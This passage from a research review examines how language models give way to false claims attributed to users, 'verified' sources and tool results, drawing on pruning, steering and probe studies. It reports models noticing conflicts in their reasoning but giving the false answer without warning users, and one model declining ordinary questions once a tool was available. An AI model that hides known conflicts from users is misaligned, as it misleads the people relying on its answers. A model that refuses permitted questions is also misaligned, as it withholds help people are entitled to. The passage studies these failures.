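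A note attributing a false answer to "the verified source" displaced between 44.7% and 87.5% of correct answers in seven of the eight models tested. In the eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, it displaced only 0.6%, although the scoring program could read just 77% of that model's replies. Most models were less affected by a user who wrote "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure" about the same false answer. The verified source raised Grok-4.20's error rate by 79.6 percentage points, while the user raised it by 0.8. In GPT-OSS-20B, the increases were 79.3 and 20.8 points. In Qwen3.5-27B, however, the user's effect was 85% as large as the source's.

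Whether "verified" deserves this much weight depends on who wrote it. The word appears in the same text as the claim, and anyone who can plant a false answer in a web page can also call it verified. Suppose half the sources labeled "verified" are right 90% of the time, as the label implies, and the other half are right only 50% of the time. Labeled sources are then right 70% of the time on average, so a model that is 90% sure of its own answer should keep it.

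### Which sources models prefer when they know nothing

A model's own knowledge complicates these tests, because what it learned in training can counteract the label's effect. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this by using invented people, places and products. They gave 13 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and asked which value was right. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. They tested each model on 7,440 pairs of tables, with every pair shown in both orders.

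All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one without. When both tables had sources, 11 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. Models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender and academic title had only weak effects.

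Some of these preferences are reasonable, such as trusting a civil registry for a date of birth. Follower counts are a poorer guide to accuracy. The prompts contained too little information to settle most of the conflicts, but when Schuster and colleagues offered an option to say so, many models rarely chose it. Two of the three OLMo-2 models gave that option a probability of 0.2%.

When the less credible source's information appeared more than once, models could come to prefer it to the more credible source's information. By the earlier calculation, a repeated statement adds no evidence unless it comes from someone with independent knowledge. Further training reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences, so the bias is at least partly separable from those preferences.

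Because the facts were invented, this experiment measures how labels affect the model's choice between two unfamiliar answers. It doesn't show how much a newspaper's name would strengthen a false claim about Laika, whose flight the model already knows about.

### Agreement without an audience

Researchers usually call a model's deference to a user's mistaken beliefs *sycophancy*, and often explain it as a result of training that rewards answers people like. This would explain deference to users but not to other sources, such as textbooks. Shapira and colleagues tested the explanation by having the user and another source endorse different wrong options in the same prompt. When a model changed its answer, it chose the more credible source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

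Depending on the condition, the instructions also told the model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, the instructions said the score would depend solely on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by a similar amount either way.

This result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions about whether the user would receive the reply, so the researchers added a choice whose score depended on those instructions. In one version, an option called RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4. The models could use this information when the score depended on it, so their agreement with the user doesn't seem to depend on whether the user will see the reply. But it could still come from training on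 human approval, since a habit formed in that training might persist without an audience.

A model that rarely agrees with users can also reject valid corrections. In a further comparison, the model had initially answered half of the questions wrongly, and the added claim gave the correct answer to those. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the same suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 thus resisted the user better, but it distinguished less between a user and a credible source and rejected many correct answers.

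Shapira and colleagues point out that such differences between models could reflect how firmly each model holds its first answer, which is another form of the weak-learning explanation. They therefore also tested different instructions on the same model. Prompts that discouraged agreement with the user also reduced the influence of credible sources, even though the prompts didn't mention other sources. In the frontier models, the reductions in user influence and source influence were correlated at 0.87.

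### Weights that support both kinds of deference

If the same parts of a model produce deference to users and to other sources, then damaging the parts responsible for one should weaken the other. Shapira and colleagues tried this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples per model in which it had given up a correct answer because a user suggested a wrong option or expressed doubt. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would increase the loss, a measure of how unlikely the model finds a given reply:

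estimated increase in loss = −w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

A large positive score means that removing the weight should make the deferential reply less likely. The researchers protected weights that mattered for neutral questions and general instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million of those eligible. None of the examples used to select the weights contained a claim from an expert, reference work or tool.

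After this pruning, the rate at which Llama gave way to the user on new questions fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size made almost no difference. The models then received claims from credible sources, some true and some false. The table shows how far each claim moved the log-odds towards the answer it named.

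| Claim | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Wrong answer from a credible source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Correct answer from the user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Correct answer from a credible source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Pruning reduced the effect of every kind of claim, including corrections. In Llama, useful corrections from credible sources lost slightly more of their effect than false claims did. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, changed by less than one point in both models, so greater knowledge doesn't explain why they resisted false claims better. In the margin-and-push formula, the push became smaller while the knowledge stayed about the same.

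In the original figures for Llama, the user's bare assertion multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 270, and attributing the claim to a credible source multiplied them by about 660. The source label therefore added a factor of about 2.5, and most of the effect came from the assertion itself. In Qwen, the label added a much larger factor of about 5,000.

These pushes are much larger than the evidence warrants. Some prompts gave the source's accuracy as 90%. With four or five options per question, such a source should multiply the odds of its answer by 27 to 36. Llama's odds shifted by as much as would be justified if its credible sources were right more than 99% of the time (all calculated here). Qwen's figure of 24.97 corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 70 billion. Small models often give option letters probabilities extremely close to zero or one, so this factor is probably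 a poor guide to how firmly the model would keep to the answer if tested in other ways.

Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources. The new selection included 38.8% of the 1,000 weights they had chosen for deference to users in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. A selection based on factual recall included about 1% or less. Repeating the user-based selection with new examples recovered 84.7% and 69.9%, respectively, so the weights selected for users and for sources overlap substantially, but well short of completely.

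### Separate directions for sources and users

Because the overlap is incomplete, some parts may respond only to sources or only to users, and Kumar and Chopra looked for these. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model reads. To get a *source direction*, the researchers averaged the activations for prompts in which a verified source endorsed a wrong answer, then subtracted the average for the same questions without an endorsement. They calculated a user direction the same way, from prompts in which a user claimed to be an expert.

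To test what a direction does, they removed it from the activations while the model processed a prompt:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the original list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length one. The product h · v measures how much of the direction is present in h, and the formula subtracts that amount. The table gives the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often the model followed the wrong answer.

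| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from source | Wrong answer from user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction did little to reduce deference to sources, so training a model to stand up to users may leave it just as likely to accept a false "verified" claim. In OLMo-3.1-32B, however, removing the source direction reduced deference to users at least as much as removing the user direction did. The results for OLMo-2-32B were unclear, because removing an unrelated direction for the model's assistant persona had about the same effect on deference to sources. In Gemma-4, the model that reacted so strongly to "verified", none of the directions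 tested gave reliable control.

Removing the source direction had a smaller effect when the claim appeared in a more realistic place than a short note beside the question. In four models, it lowered agreement with the wrong answer by about 20 to 31 points when the same attribution appeared in a system message or a retrieved document, compared with 57 to 70 points for the inserted notes above. This is partly because the models followed claims in these places less to begin with. Qwen3.5-27B followed 84.9% of inserted notes but only 41.0% of retrieved documents, so a fall of 31 points still removed about three quarters of its deference to the documents.

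The source and user directions are almost parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.995, where 1 would mean identical directions. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both contain a large shared part, which represents that someone has endorsed an answer, and a small part specific to the speaker. To test the specific part, they took the difference between source and user activations, removed what the two had in common, and added the remainder back with its sign reversed. This made the activations for a source's claim more like those for a user's, and closed 55% to 61% of the gap between how often models followed sources and how often they followed users, with no change to the prompt.

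The shared part could explain why pruning by Shapira and colleagues weakened both kinds of deference. It may also explain why adding a direction learned from source endorsements made models give in to users more easily. With the direction added, GPT-OSS-20B abandoned a correct position in 91% of five-turn conversations with a persistent user, up from 39%. But in at least one of these conversations its later replies became repetitive loops, so the change may partly reflect damage to the model. The two studies also used different models and methods, and neither tested whether the shared part is the same in both.

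Removing a direction based on source endorsements in general also lowered Qwen3.5-27B's agreement with false claims labelled as verified on trivia, from 42.7% to 5.2%. Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the model could still learn from correct sources afterwards. The losses from pruning suggest that this kind of protection may also make a model less likely to accept useful corrections. Some apparent recoveries in other models resulted from the way answers were scored. In one, OLMo-3.1-32B wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959 and then added "Born in 1961" after an answer marker, which the scoring program counted as correct.

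### Weak effects on search results

Labels made much less difference when Yang and colleagues attached them to altered search results. They tested six models with three kinds of label: the name of a site, a numerical reliability score, or the word "Low" or "High". The average adoption rates in the table include questions the models could not answer without the tool.

| Label on the search results | Mean adoption rate |
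|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Reuters | 72.2% |
| Reddit | 72.0% |
| X | 71.1% |
| Score of 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Score of 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Score of 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Low | 70.3% |
| High | 74.9% |

The runs with labels also included an instruction to consider them, so comparing these runs with the unlabeled ones mixes two changes. GPT-OSS-20B adopted the false answer 81.4% of the time without labels and 74.6% of the time when the label was "High". That drop can't be because the label made the source seem less reliable. Comparing "Low" with "High" avoids this problem because both had the instruction. All six models adopted the false answer less often under "Low" than under "High", but the average difference was only 4.6 points.

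The labels had a weak effect partly because the six models could answer only about 53% of the questions on their own. When a model can't answer a question, repeating even a source with a poor record may be its best option. If the labels affected only the questions the models could answer, the difference between "Low" and "High" on those questions would be about 9 points, which is still much smaller than the effect of "verified" in the trivia experiment.

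Ignorance can't explain all of the adoption under a very low score. With a score of 0.10, the models adopted the false answer 71.5% of the time overall. Even if they adopted it on all of the 47% of questions they couldn't answer, they must also have adopted it on nearly half of the questions they could answer. These estimates are rough because the accuracy and adoption rates don't cover exactly the same runs. A model that took the score to mean a 10% chance of being right should have kept its own answer to almost all of the questions it could answer.

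The search results probably outweighed the labels. Each trivia note was a single sentence, with "verified" right beside the false answer. The edited search passages were longer, and several could repeat the false answer. The repetition effect that Schuster and colleagues found would then counteract a low rating. A label can also weaken the passages' influence considerably without changing the answer. If the passages together multiply the odds of the false answer by 1,000 and a "Low" label cuts that factor to 200, a model that began 99% sure of the correct answer will still give the false one.

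## Whether the model still has the fact when it gives the false answer

A model may answer "Albert II" after a web search because the results outweighed what it had learned, so it now treats Albert II as the more likely answer. It may instead have copied the name without recalling Laika. Or it may still favour Laika but give the tool's answer, perhaps because the conversation reads like a request to report what the search found.

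Weak learning mainly predicts that the tool results outweigh the fact. It could also help explain why the fact never comes up, since a model may recall a weakly learned fact only when nothing else suggests an answer. But it doesn't explain why a model would favour one answer and report another, so if models do this, weak learning can't be the whole explanation. Presentation can explain all three cases, because presenting a claim as a tool result could give it more weight, make recall seem unnecessary, or suggest that the user wants the tool's answer. If the model does compare the two answers and favours the false one, the cause could be either weak learning of the fact or a strong effect of presentation.

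The margin-and-push formula can't distinguish these cases because it describes only the odds of the final answers. Researchers have instead read models' reasoning, examined their activations, and changed their instructions to see whether the correct answer comes back.

### What models write before the false answer

Yang and colleagues studied the reasoning that six models produced just before the final answer in runs where the models adopted a plausible false value. GPT-5.6-Luna judged this reasoning without seeing the final answer. It recorded a conflict if the tested model wrote that a tool result was wrong, suspicious or at odds with another belief or calculation. It also recorded any mention of the correct value, even if the tested model didn't endorse it.

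| Model | Code executor: correct value | Code executor: conflict | Search: correct value | Search: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 73.0% | 87.9% | 17.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 64.2% | 96.0% | 28.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 4.1% | 8.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.4% | 13.8% | 5.8% | 9.4% |

The two Qwen models usually wrote down the correct number before passing on a false one from the code executor. Qwen3-30B-Think did so in 259 of the 355 runs where it passed on a false number, and it warned the user in none of the 355. In those 259 runs, the correct number was in the model's own reasoning, so it can't have repeated the tool's number for lack of an alternative.

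It is less clear which number the model favoured by the end. Python is normally far more reliable at logarithms than a language model without tools, so the model may have concluded that its own number was wrong. Or it may have doubted the output and reported it anyway, because it had been told to solve the problem with the tool. The judge's labels don't show which happened, and written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer.

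The GPT models' reasoning rarely mentioned a conflict, but the API supplies only a summary of that reasoning, which can leave out a passing doubt. Summaries were missing for nearly half of GPT-5.4-nano's adopting search runs. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite supplied summaries for only 43 of its 519 adopting search runs. Of those summaries, 27 mentioned a conflict, but none of the 43 final answers warned the user.

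The search results are closer to the Laika case because they concern facts. In those results, the Qwen models mentioned the correct answer much less often, partly because they adopted many false answers to questions they couldn't answer alone. Even if every mention came from a question the model could answer, the correct answer would have appeared in only about two thirds of the overrides for each Qwen model (a rough estimate calculated here from the published rates). So in at least a third of overrides, the model's final reasoning probably never mentioned the answer it had given without the tool. That answer could still have appeared in earlier reasoning, before or between searches, which the researchers didn't count.

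The conflict rates are probably somewhat too high. Three people checked 403 of the Qwen search traces. The judge found nearly all the conflicts that a majority of these reviewers saw, but about 16% of the conflicts it reported were not conflicts in their view. The conflict label also covers remarks about rounding or formatting.

Even so, models wrote about conflicts far more often than they told users about them. Across search and the code executor, and for all kinds of false value, only 4.2% of the 25,659 answers that adopted the false value included a warning. Without Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned users in 53.3% of the search runs where it adopted the false value, the overall rate was 1.5%. A final answer with no warning is therefore weak evidence that the model noticed no conflict.

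### Silent and flagged adoption

In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that point out a conflict are also more likely to resist the false claim. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. This time, they put a passage supporting a wrong option before each question. The models had to write a justification of two to four sentences and then choose an answer.

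The models followed the passage more often than not on every set of questions except one, whose passages made openly counterfactual claims. They pointed out the conflict in only about a third of their responses, and all five models kept the correct answer much more often when they did. Luo and colleagues use *silent adoption* for following the passage without pointing out a conflict, and *flagged adoption* for pointing out the conflict but following the passage anyway. Silent adoption was more common, while flagged adoption was most visible in the Gemini and Qwen models.

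A model that silently adopts a false tool result may still have noticed the conflict, although Luo and colleagues take silent adoption to mean that it did not. Gemini and the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek, marked the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification a user would read. Claude was the exception, marking conflicts more often in its justification than in its reasoning.

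The link between noticing a contradiction and resisting the false answer also has more than one possible cause. A model may be more likely to do both when it has learned the fact firmly, which would fit the weak-learning explanation. The order of the response could also matter, because a model that objected to the passage in its justification had already stated its own view before it chose an answer, much as it does under prior commitment.

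In another experiment, Luo and colleagues placed false documents inside realistic requests, such as drafting a leaflet. The five models also rated how plausible each document was, from scientifically impossible to already true. They pointed out the conflict for nearly all the documents rated least plausible on average, but for only about a quarter of those rated most plausible.

A top rating means the models judged the false document to agree with established knowledge, even though they had picked the correct option when they saw the question alone. The document seems to have outweighed the fact or kept the models from recalling it, so they may not have been withholding an answer they favoured. But the ratings don't reliably predict what a model would say elsewhere. Luo and colleagues sometimes saw a model rate a document as fully plausible and then object to it when asked to use it.

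These experiments used passages in the prompt rather than tool results, and the question sets were small, with 25 to 50 candidate questions each before the accuracy filter. They show that a model can notice a false claim and still adopt it, but the rates may differ for a search result the model requested itself.

### What the probes found

A conflict may leave traces in a model's activations even if the model never writes about it. Researchers often look for these traces by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell two kinds of case apart using a weighted sum of the activations.

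Yang and colleagues trained probes on code-executor runs of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, using the activations just after the first tool return. The model accepted a correct result in one group of runs and an altered result in the other. Given one run from each group, the probes scored the run with the altered result higher 99.3% to 100% of the time, where chance is 50%.

So altered results leave a distinct trace even when the model adopts them. This doesn't show that the correct answer is still available, because the probe detects only whether a result is altered, and a result can look wrong to a model that doesn't have the right one. The harness changed every number in the output, so if a program printed the whole expression with its result, the expression would no longer match the question. The model could detect this mismatch without doing the calculation. Some of the results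 were also about 100 times too large or too small.

The two groups also contained different mixtures of problems. Gemma-4-31B never adopted the smaller alterations in addition or modulo problems, so a probe could classify any such problem as having a correct result. For this model, a classifier given only the type of operation would rank about 76% of pairs correctly (calculated here from the adoption rates for the smaller alterations). The probe did much better, but 76% is a fairer baseline than 50%.

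*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) had a similar problem. Its probe predicted with 97% accuracy how a model would resolve a conflict between instructions, but a classifier that used only a short description of each test case, and no activations, reached 80%.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports a more direct test of stored facts. It compared a model's activations for passages that agreed with the answer it had given from memory and passages that conflicted with that answer. The activations formed two clearly separate clusters. The model would need some trace of its stored answer to separate the passages this way, unless the conflicting ones also differed in other ways, such as how believable they were. Even then, a trace wouldn't show that the model still favoured its stored answer over the one in the passage.

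A model's output scores can contain information that its answers don't reveal, as *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows for logic. A small model judged 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and it answered "yes" every time, although half the conclusions were invalid. But ranking the conclusions by the gap between its "yes" and "no" scores separated valid from invalid ones at 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 82%. The probes on code results don't provide that kind of evidence, because they don't compare the model's score for the true answer with its score for the false one.

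### Correct answers lost when nothing contradicts them

Models can also answer fewer questions correctly when they are merely offered a tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 mostly easy questions, such as the capital of Australia, then asked them again with a tool available that covered a related subject but wasn't needed for the answer. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

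| Model | Correct with no tool | Correct with tool available | Called the tool | Correct with tool and added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
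| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost about three quarters of its correct answers when a tool was available, but it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so most of its losses occurred with no tool output in the conversation. For example, it correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when it had a weather tool. Llama 3.3 70B called the tool in most trials, so its losses may be due more to unnecessary calls.

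Weak learning alone can't explain these losses. Even if a model only slightly favors the correct answer, it should still give that answer when nothing in the conversation supports another. The losses also don't match how much the models knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score without a tool and lost about a third of its answers, while GPT-OSS-20B scored lower and lost almost none. Each question ran only once per condition, so chance accounts for some of the changes, but the models got fewer than 2% of the questions wrong without a tool.

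The last column of the table shows that much of the lost knowledge was still available. Paturi and colleagues added an instruction saying that the tool was optional and didn't limit what the model could answer. The instruction contained no facts about the questions, yet it raised the scores of the four affected models by 28 to 46 percentage points. Even without the instruction, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 lost answers when the conversation already included a successful use of the tool for another question, though they lost 232 others.

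These losses differ from the Laika case because the models often declined to answer, whereas an override requires a false answer. They still complicate using no-tool answers as a baseline, since a model may be less likely to answer from memory once it has a tool. But this effect can't be the main cause of overrides in every model. GPT-OSS-20B kept nearly all its answers when a tool was merely available, yet it lost 74.9% of its correct answers when it received plausible false results in the search test by Yang and colleagues.

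### Instructions as a test

If a model answers "Laika" again when told to compare search results with its prior knowledge, it must have had the fact available, because the instruction contains no information about animals in space. In the search test, a second search couldn't have supplied the answer either, because the researchers removed it from the results. A model that still gives the false answer may also have the fact but fail to use it under that particular instruction.

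Yang and colleagues tried three added instructions on six models. In Compare, they told the model to check the result against its own knowledge before answering. In Verify, they told it to run a different follow-up search or calculation if the result conflicted with its knowledge. In Disclose, they told it to describe any unresolved conflict to the user. The table gives the average adoption rates for plausible false values.

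| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The instructions reduced adoption only modestly, and the search figures overstate the reduction because the instructions also changed which questions exposed a model to altered results. On questions where the model saw altered results both with and without the instruction, adoption fell by 5.3 points under Compare, 4.0 under Verify and 2.9 under Disclose. When the model avoided the false answer, it didn't necessarily give the correct one, since it may have given another wrong answer or none.

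The Compare instruction helped most on material the models were likely to know. In search, it lowered adoption from 72.6% to 60.0% for facts that never change, but only from 80.3% to 76.0% for fast-changing ones. In the sub-agent's summaries, adoption fell from 33.0% to 11.4% for nineteenth-century novels, but only from 58.2% to 54.1% for papers published after the models' training. This suggests that the instruction led models to use knowledge they already had.

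The result for novels may overstate how much knowledge the models recovered. When the sub-agent's summaries were correct, the Compare instruction lowered the accuracy of the models' own summaries of novels from 60.0% to 49.5%. Under this instruction, some summaries may have left out the claim the researchers were checking, whether it was true or false.

The results for GPT-5.4-nano are the clearest sign that a model normally doesn't compare a tool's result with its own answer. It could solve 93.6% of the problems without the tool, yet it adopted false code results 60.4% of the time, and its reasoning summaries almost never mentioned the correct number when it did. Verify cut the adoption rate to 31.3%. When a user stated the false number and the model had no tool, it adopted that number in only 1.0% of cases. Most likely, the model usually accepts the code executor's output without working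 out the answer itself. These problems test the ability to calculate, so the result may not apply to stored facts.

An instruction's effect can depend on how specific it is. In the photograph test by Liu and colleagues, telling the model to distrust tool outputs that contradicted the image restored part of its original confidence. But *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that prompting agents to check each tool call did not close the gap between how often they reacted to error messages and how often they reacted to plausible wrong values.

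Requiring the model to write down the result of its check may work better. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool returns with no usable value, such as an account balance made of random symbols. In 14.10% of its replies, the model presented a value without warning or gave a false reason for declining. That rate fell to 0.87% when the model first had to state whether the retrieval had succeeded.

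The values in that experiment were fictional, so the model had no stored facts to recover. It could recognise a failed retrieval, but may have checked for one only when it had to produce the required statement. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether the model had previously detected such failures without reporting them or had not detected them at all.

### Further training and steering

Another possible test is to train a model to handle false results better. Yang and colleagues trained three models on other questions with artificial search results, then tested them on the original search questions. This training probably taught the models little about the facts in the test, so if they had then adopted far fewer false results, that would have suggested that they already had those facts and had learned to use them.

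Training had only a small effect on how often the models adopted a false tool result. Direct preference optimisation used 327 pairs of replies, each pair responding to the same false result, and trained the model to prefer the reply that resisted it. This lowered adoption by 4.7 points in Qwen3-30B, 1.4 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.1 in Gemma-4-31B, but only the change in Qwen3-30B was clearly larger than chance. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers lowered adoption by 2.5 points in Qwen3-30B and slightly raised it in the other two models.

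Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful conversations raised its adoption of false results by about 12 points, and by about 10 when the examples included some in which a model resisted a false result. All the examples came from Qwen3-30B, which may have made them less suitable for a different model. The training sets were also small, and the second had only 64 examples of resistance, so these failures are weak evidence about whether the model still had the facts.

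Yang and colleagues also tried steering the models on 100 new problems by adding the direction that separates activations after altered code results from those after correct ones. If this direction only controlled distrust of the tool, adding it should have reduced adoption of the altered results, and reversing it should have increased adoption.

Steering at low strength lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption of false results from 58% to 45% and raised its correct answers from 23% to 29%. At the highest strength, adoption fell to 3%, but the model answered only 2% of problems correctly, and only 10% when the tool was right.

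In Gemma-4-31B, low-strength steering barely changed adoption but reduced correct answers from 17% to 7%. Steering in the opposite direction raised correct answers to as much as 36%, so the direction evidently affects more than trust in the tool. The models could write only 300 tokens per turn, which left little room to work out a hard calculation by hand. Steering could therefore suppress a false answer without giving the model a fair chance to produce the correct one.

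### Recovery after one false result

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined what happens when a model receives genuine tool results after a false one. The researchers took runs in which a model had used tools to answer a question requiring several linked facts. They replaced one important tool result with a faulty one, such as a wrong or irrelevant passage, and let the model continue with working tools.

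Across 3,175 such runs with three models, 87.5% of the judged runs still reached the correct answer. In 54.8% of judged runs, or nearly two thirds of the recoveries, the model did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. The models often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually not fluent false evidence. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%.

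A model can therefore adopt a false claim and later drop it without mentioning either change. But recovery in these runs doesn't show that the model still had the correct fact in memory, because a later correct tool result could have supplied it again. The models had also used tools in the original successful runs, so they may never have known the answers on their own.

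## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most experiments described so far vary either how well a model knows a fact or the wording, timing or stated source of a false claim. To separate the explanations, an experiment has to vary both and measure the result on a scale where margin and push are additive.

### Lucky answers and rates near the limits

A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time has a 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648 probability of passing the two-out-of-three test that Yang and colleagues used. If the model answers correctly 60% of the time for half the facts in a study and 99% of the time for the other half, about 39% of the facts that pass come from the 60% group.

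Weak facts also produce apparent overrides that the tool result did not cause. If all of the other 40% of the probability is on the false answer, the model will give that answer in 40% of new attempts with no search result. A stricter rule, such as the thirty correct answers out of thirty that Xu and colleagues required, removes nearly all of these facts, but it also removes most of the weak facts that the experiment needs to compare with firm ones.

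A better design keeps every fact and records how well the model knows it. *KScope* (2025) classifies a model's knowledge of each question as consistent, conflicting or absent. When the knowledge was conflicting, the correct answer was usually among those the model favored, so such a question could easily pass a two-out-of-three test. *LUMOS* (2026) classifies facts by whether they appear in the training data and whether the model answers correctly, and adds measures of confidence and consistency. Researchers could then mark a correct answer as a possible guess if the fact doesn't appear in the training data.

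The tool can also affect which questions a study counts. In Yang and colleagues' search test, GPT-5.4-mini adopted the false answer in 72.0% of the runs in which it saw one, compared with 56.1% under the Compare instruction. But on the 316 questions where it saw the false answer under both instructions, the rates were 70.2% and 67.1%. Most of the apparent improvement came from 85 other questions, on which it saw the false answer only under the Compare instruction and adopted it 13 times.

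Rates close to 0% or 100% can also hide differences in margin between problems in the same set. For example, GPT-OSS-120B adopted all of the less severely altered logarithms, including the half with the wrong sign, while Gemma-4-31B adopted none of the false sums.

A difference between groups is much harder to detect when nearly all the answers are false. Suppose the odds of a false answer are ten times as high for one group of facts as for another. If the rates of false answers are 99.9% and 99%, a study needs about 1,060 trials per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 76% and 24%, which have the same odds ratio, it needs about 14 per group (both figures calculated here). A graded measure also helps because it can detect a shift too small to change the answer. Augenstein describes one such measure, a persuasion score for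 how far a competing text shifts the model's distribution of answers.

### What else changes with the channel

A claim's *channel* is the part of the conversation in which it arrives. Yang and colleagues compared three channels by giving six models false content as a tool return, as information from the user, or under a heading that marked it as context. The table shows the average override rates.

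| Content | Tool return | User message | Context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 66.7% | 71.1% | 78.9% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 26.0% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| Code output | 39.4% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

The conditions differed in more than the channel. In the search runs with a tool, the models wrote their own queries and could search more than once. In the other two conditions, they had no tool and received one fixed set of five results. The instructions also differed. With code output, the lack of a tool probably explains much of the gap, because a model that can't send a sum to a code executor has to work it out itself.

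Shapira and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the channel. In one condition, the model called a lookup tool, which returned an answer. In the other, a user told the model that the tool had returned that answer. The user's report influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's return, so the effect seems to come mainly from the mention of a lookup tool. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, kept the text and the available tools the same across channels, and used a log-odds regression to test whether the effect of the channel differed between types of model.

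The tests by Shapira and colleagues are the closest published design to the one needed here, because they cover both source labels and channels, before and after the model has answered. But the researchers varied these features in separate experiments and chose questions using a single correct answer from the model, so their results can't show whether a tool result has more effect on weak facts than on firm ones.

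*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, November 2026), a review of 116 works, calls for experiments that separate a source's authority from how persuasively its claim is written. Huang's proposed test pairs the same question with a verified update, a plausible false update or insufficient evidence, and varies the date, source and instructions while keeping the possible answers fixed. It would report both how often a model switches answers when it should and how often it switches by mistake. This would be a good test of how a model judges sources, but Huang's outline doesn't vary how firmly the model learned the original fact.

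Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues controlled what their models had learned and could read the models' probabilities exactly. But their puzzles had only one kind of contrary evidence, a tool that failed, so the researchers couldn't compare different ways of presenting evidence. The design below combines their control over learning with the variations in presentation that Shapira and colleagues used. None of the studies described here has run it in full.

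### Teaching the facts

The experimenters would take an open-weight model that can already call tools and teach it 800 invented facts, each linking a town to a river, such as "Velmora lies on the Tasken." *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses similar facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. It trains models on paraphrased statements and tests them with question formats not used in training. The proposed experiment should do the same, so that a model can't pass just by completing a familiar sentence.

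Each fact appears 10, 50, 250 or 1,250 times, either as one repeated sentence or in varied wordings, with 100 facts in each of the eight combinations. For the varied facts, the experimenters can follow *How do language models learn facts?*, which generated a new version of a biography each time it came up in training. They would adjust the counts in a pilot until the models' answers without the tool ranged from barely better than chance to almost certain.

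The experimenters train eight copies of the model and rotate the facts among the combinations, so that each fact appears in every combination, one per copy. If the name Tasken is easy to remember, it helps all the combinations equally. Another 100 towns appear in training without a river.

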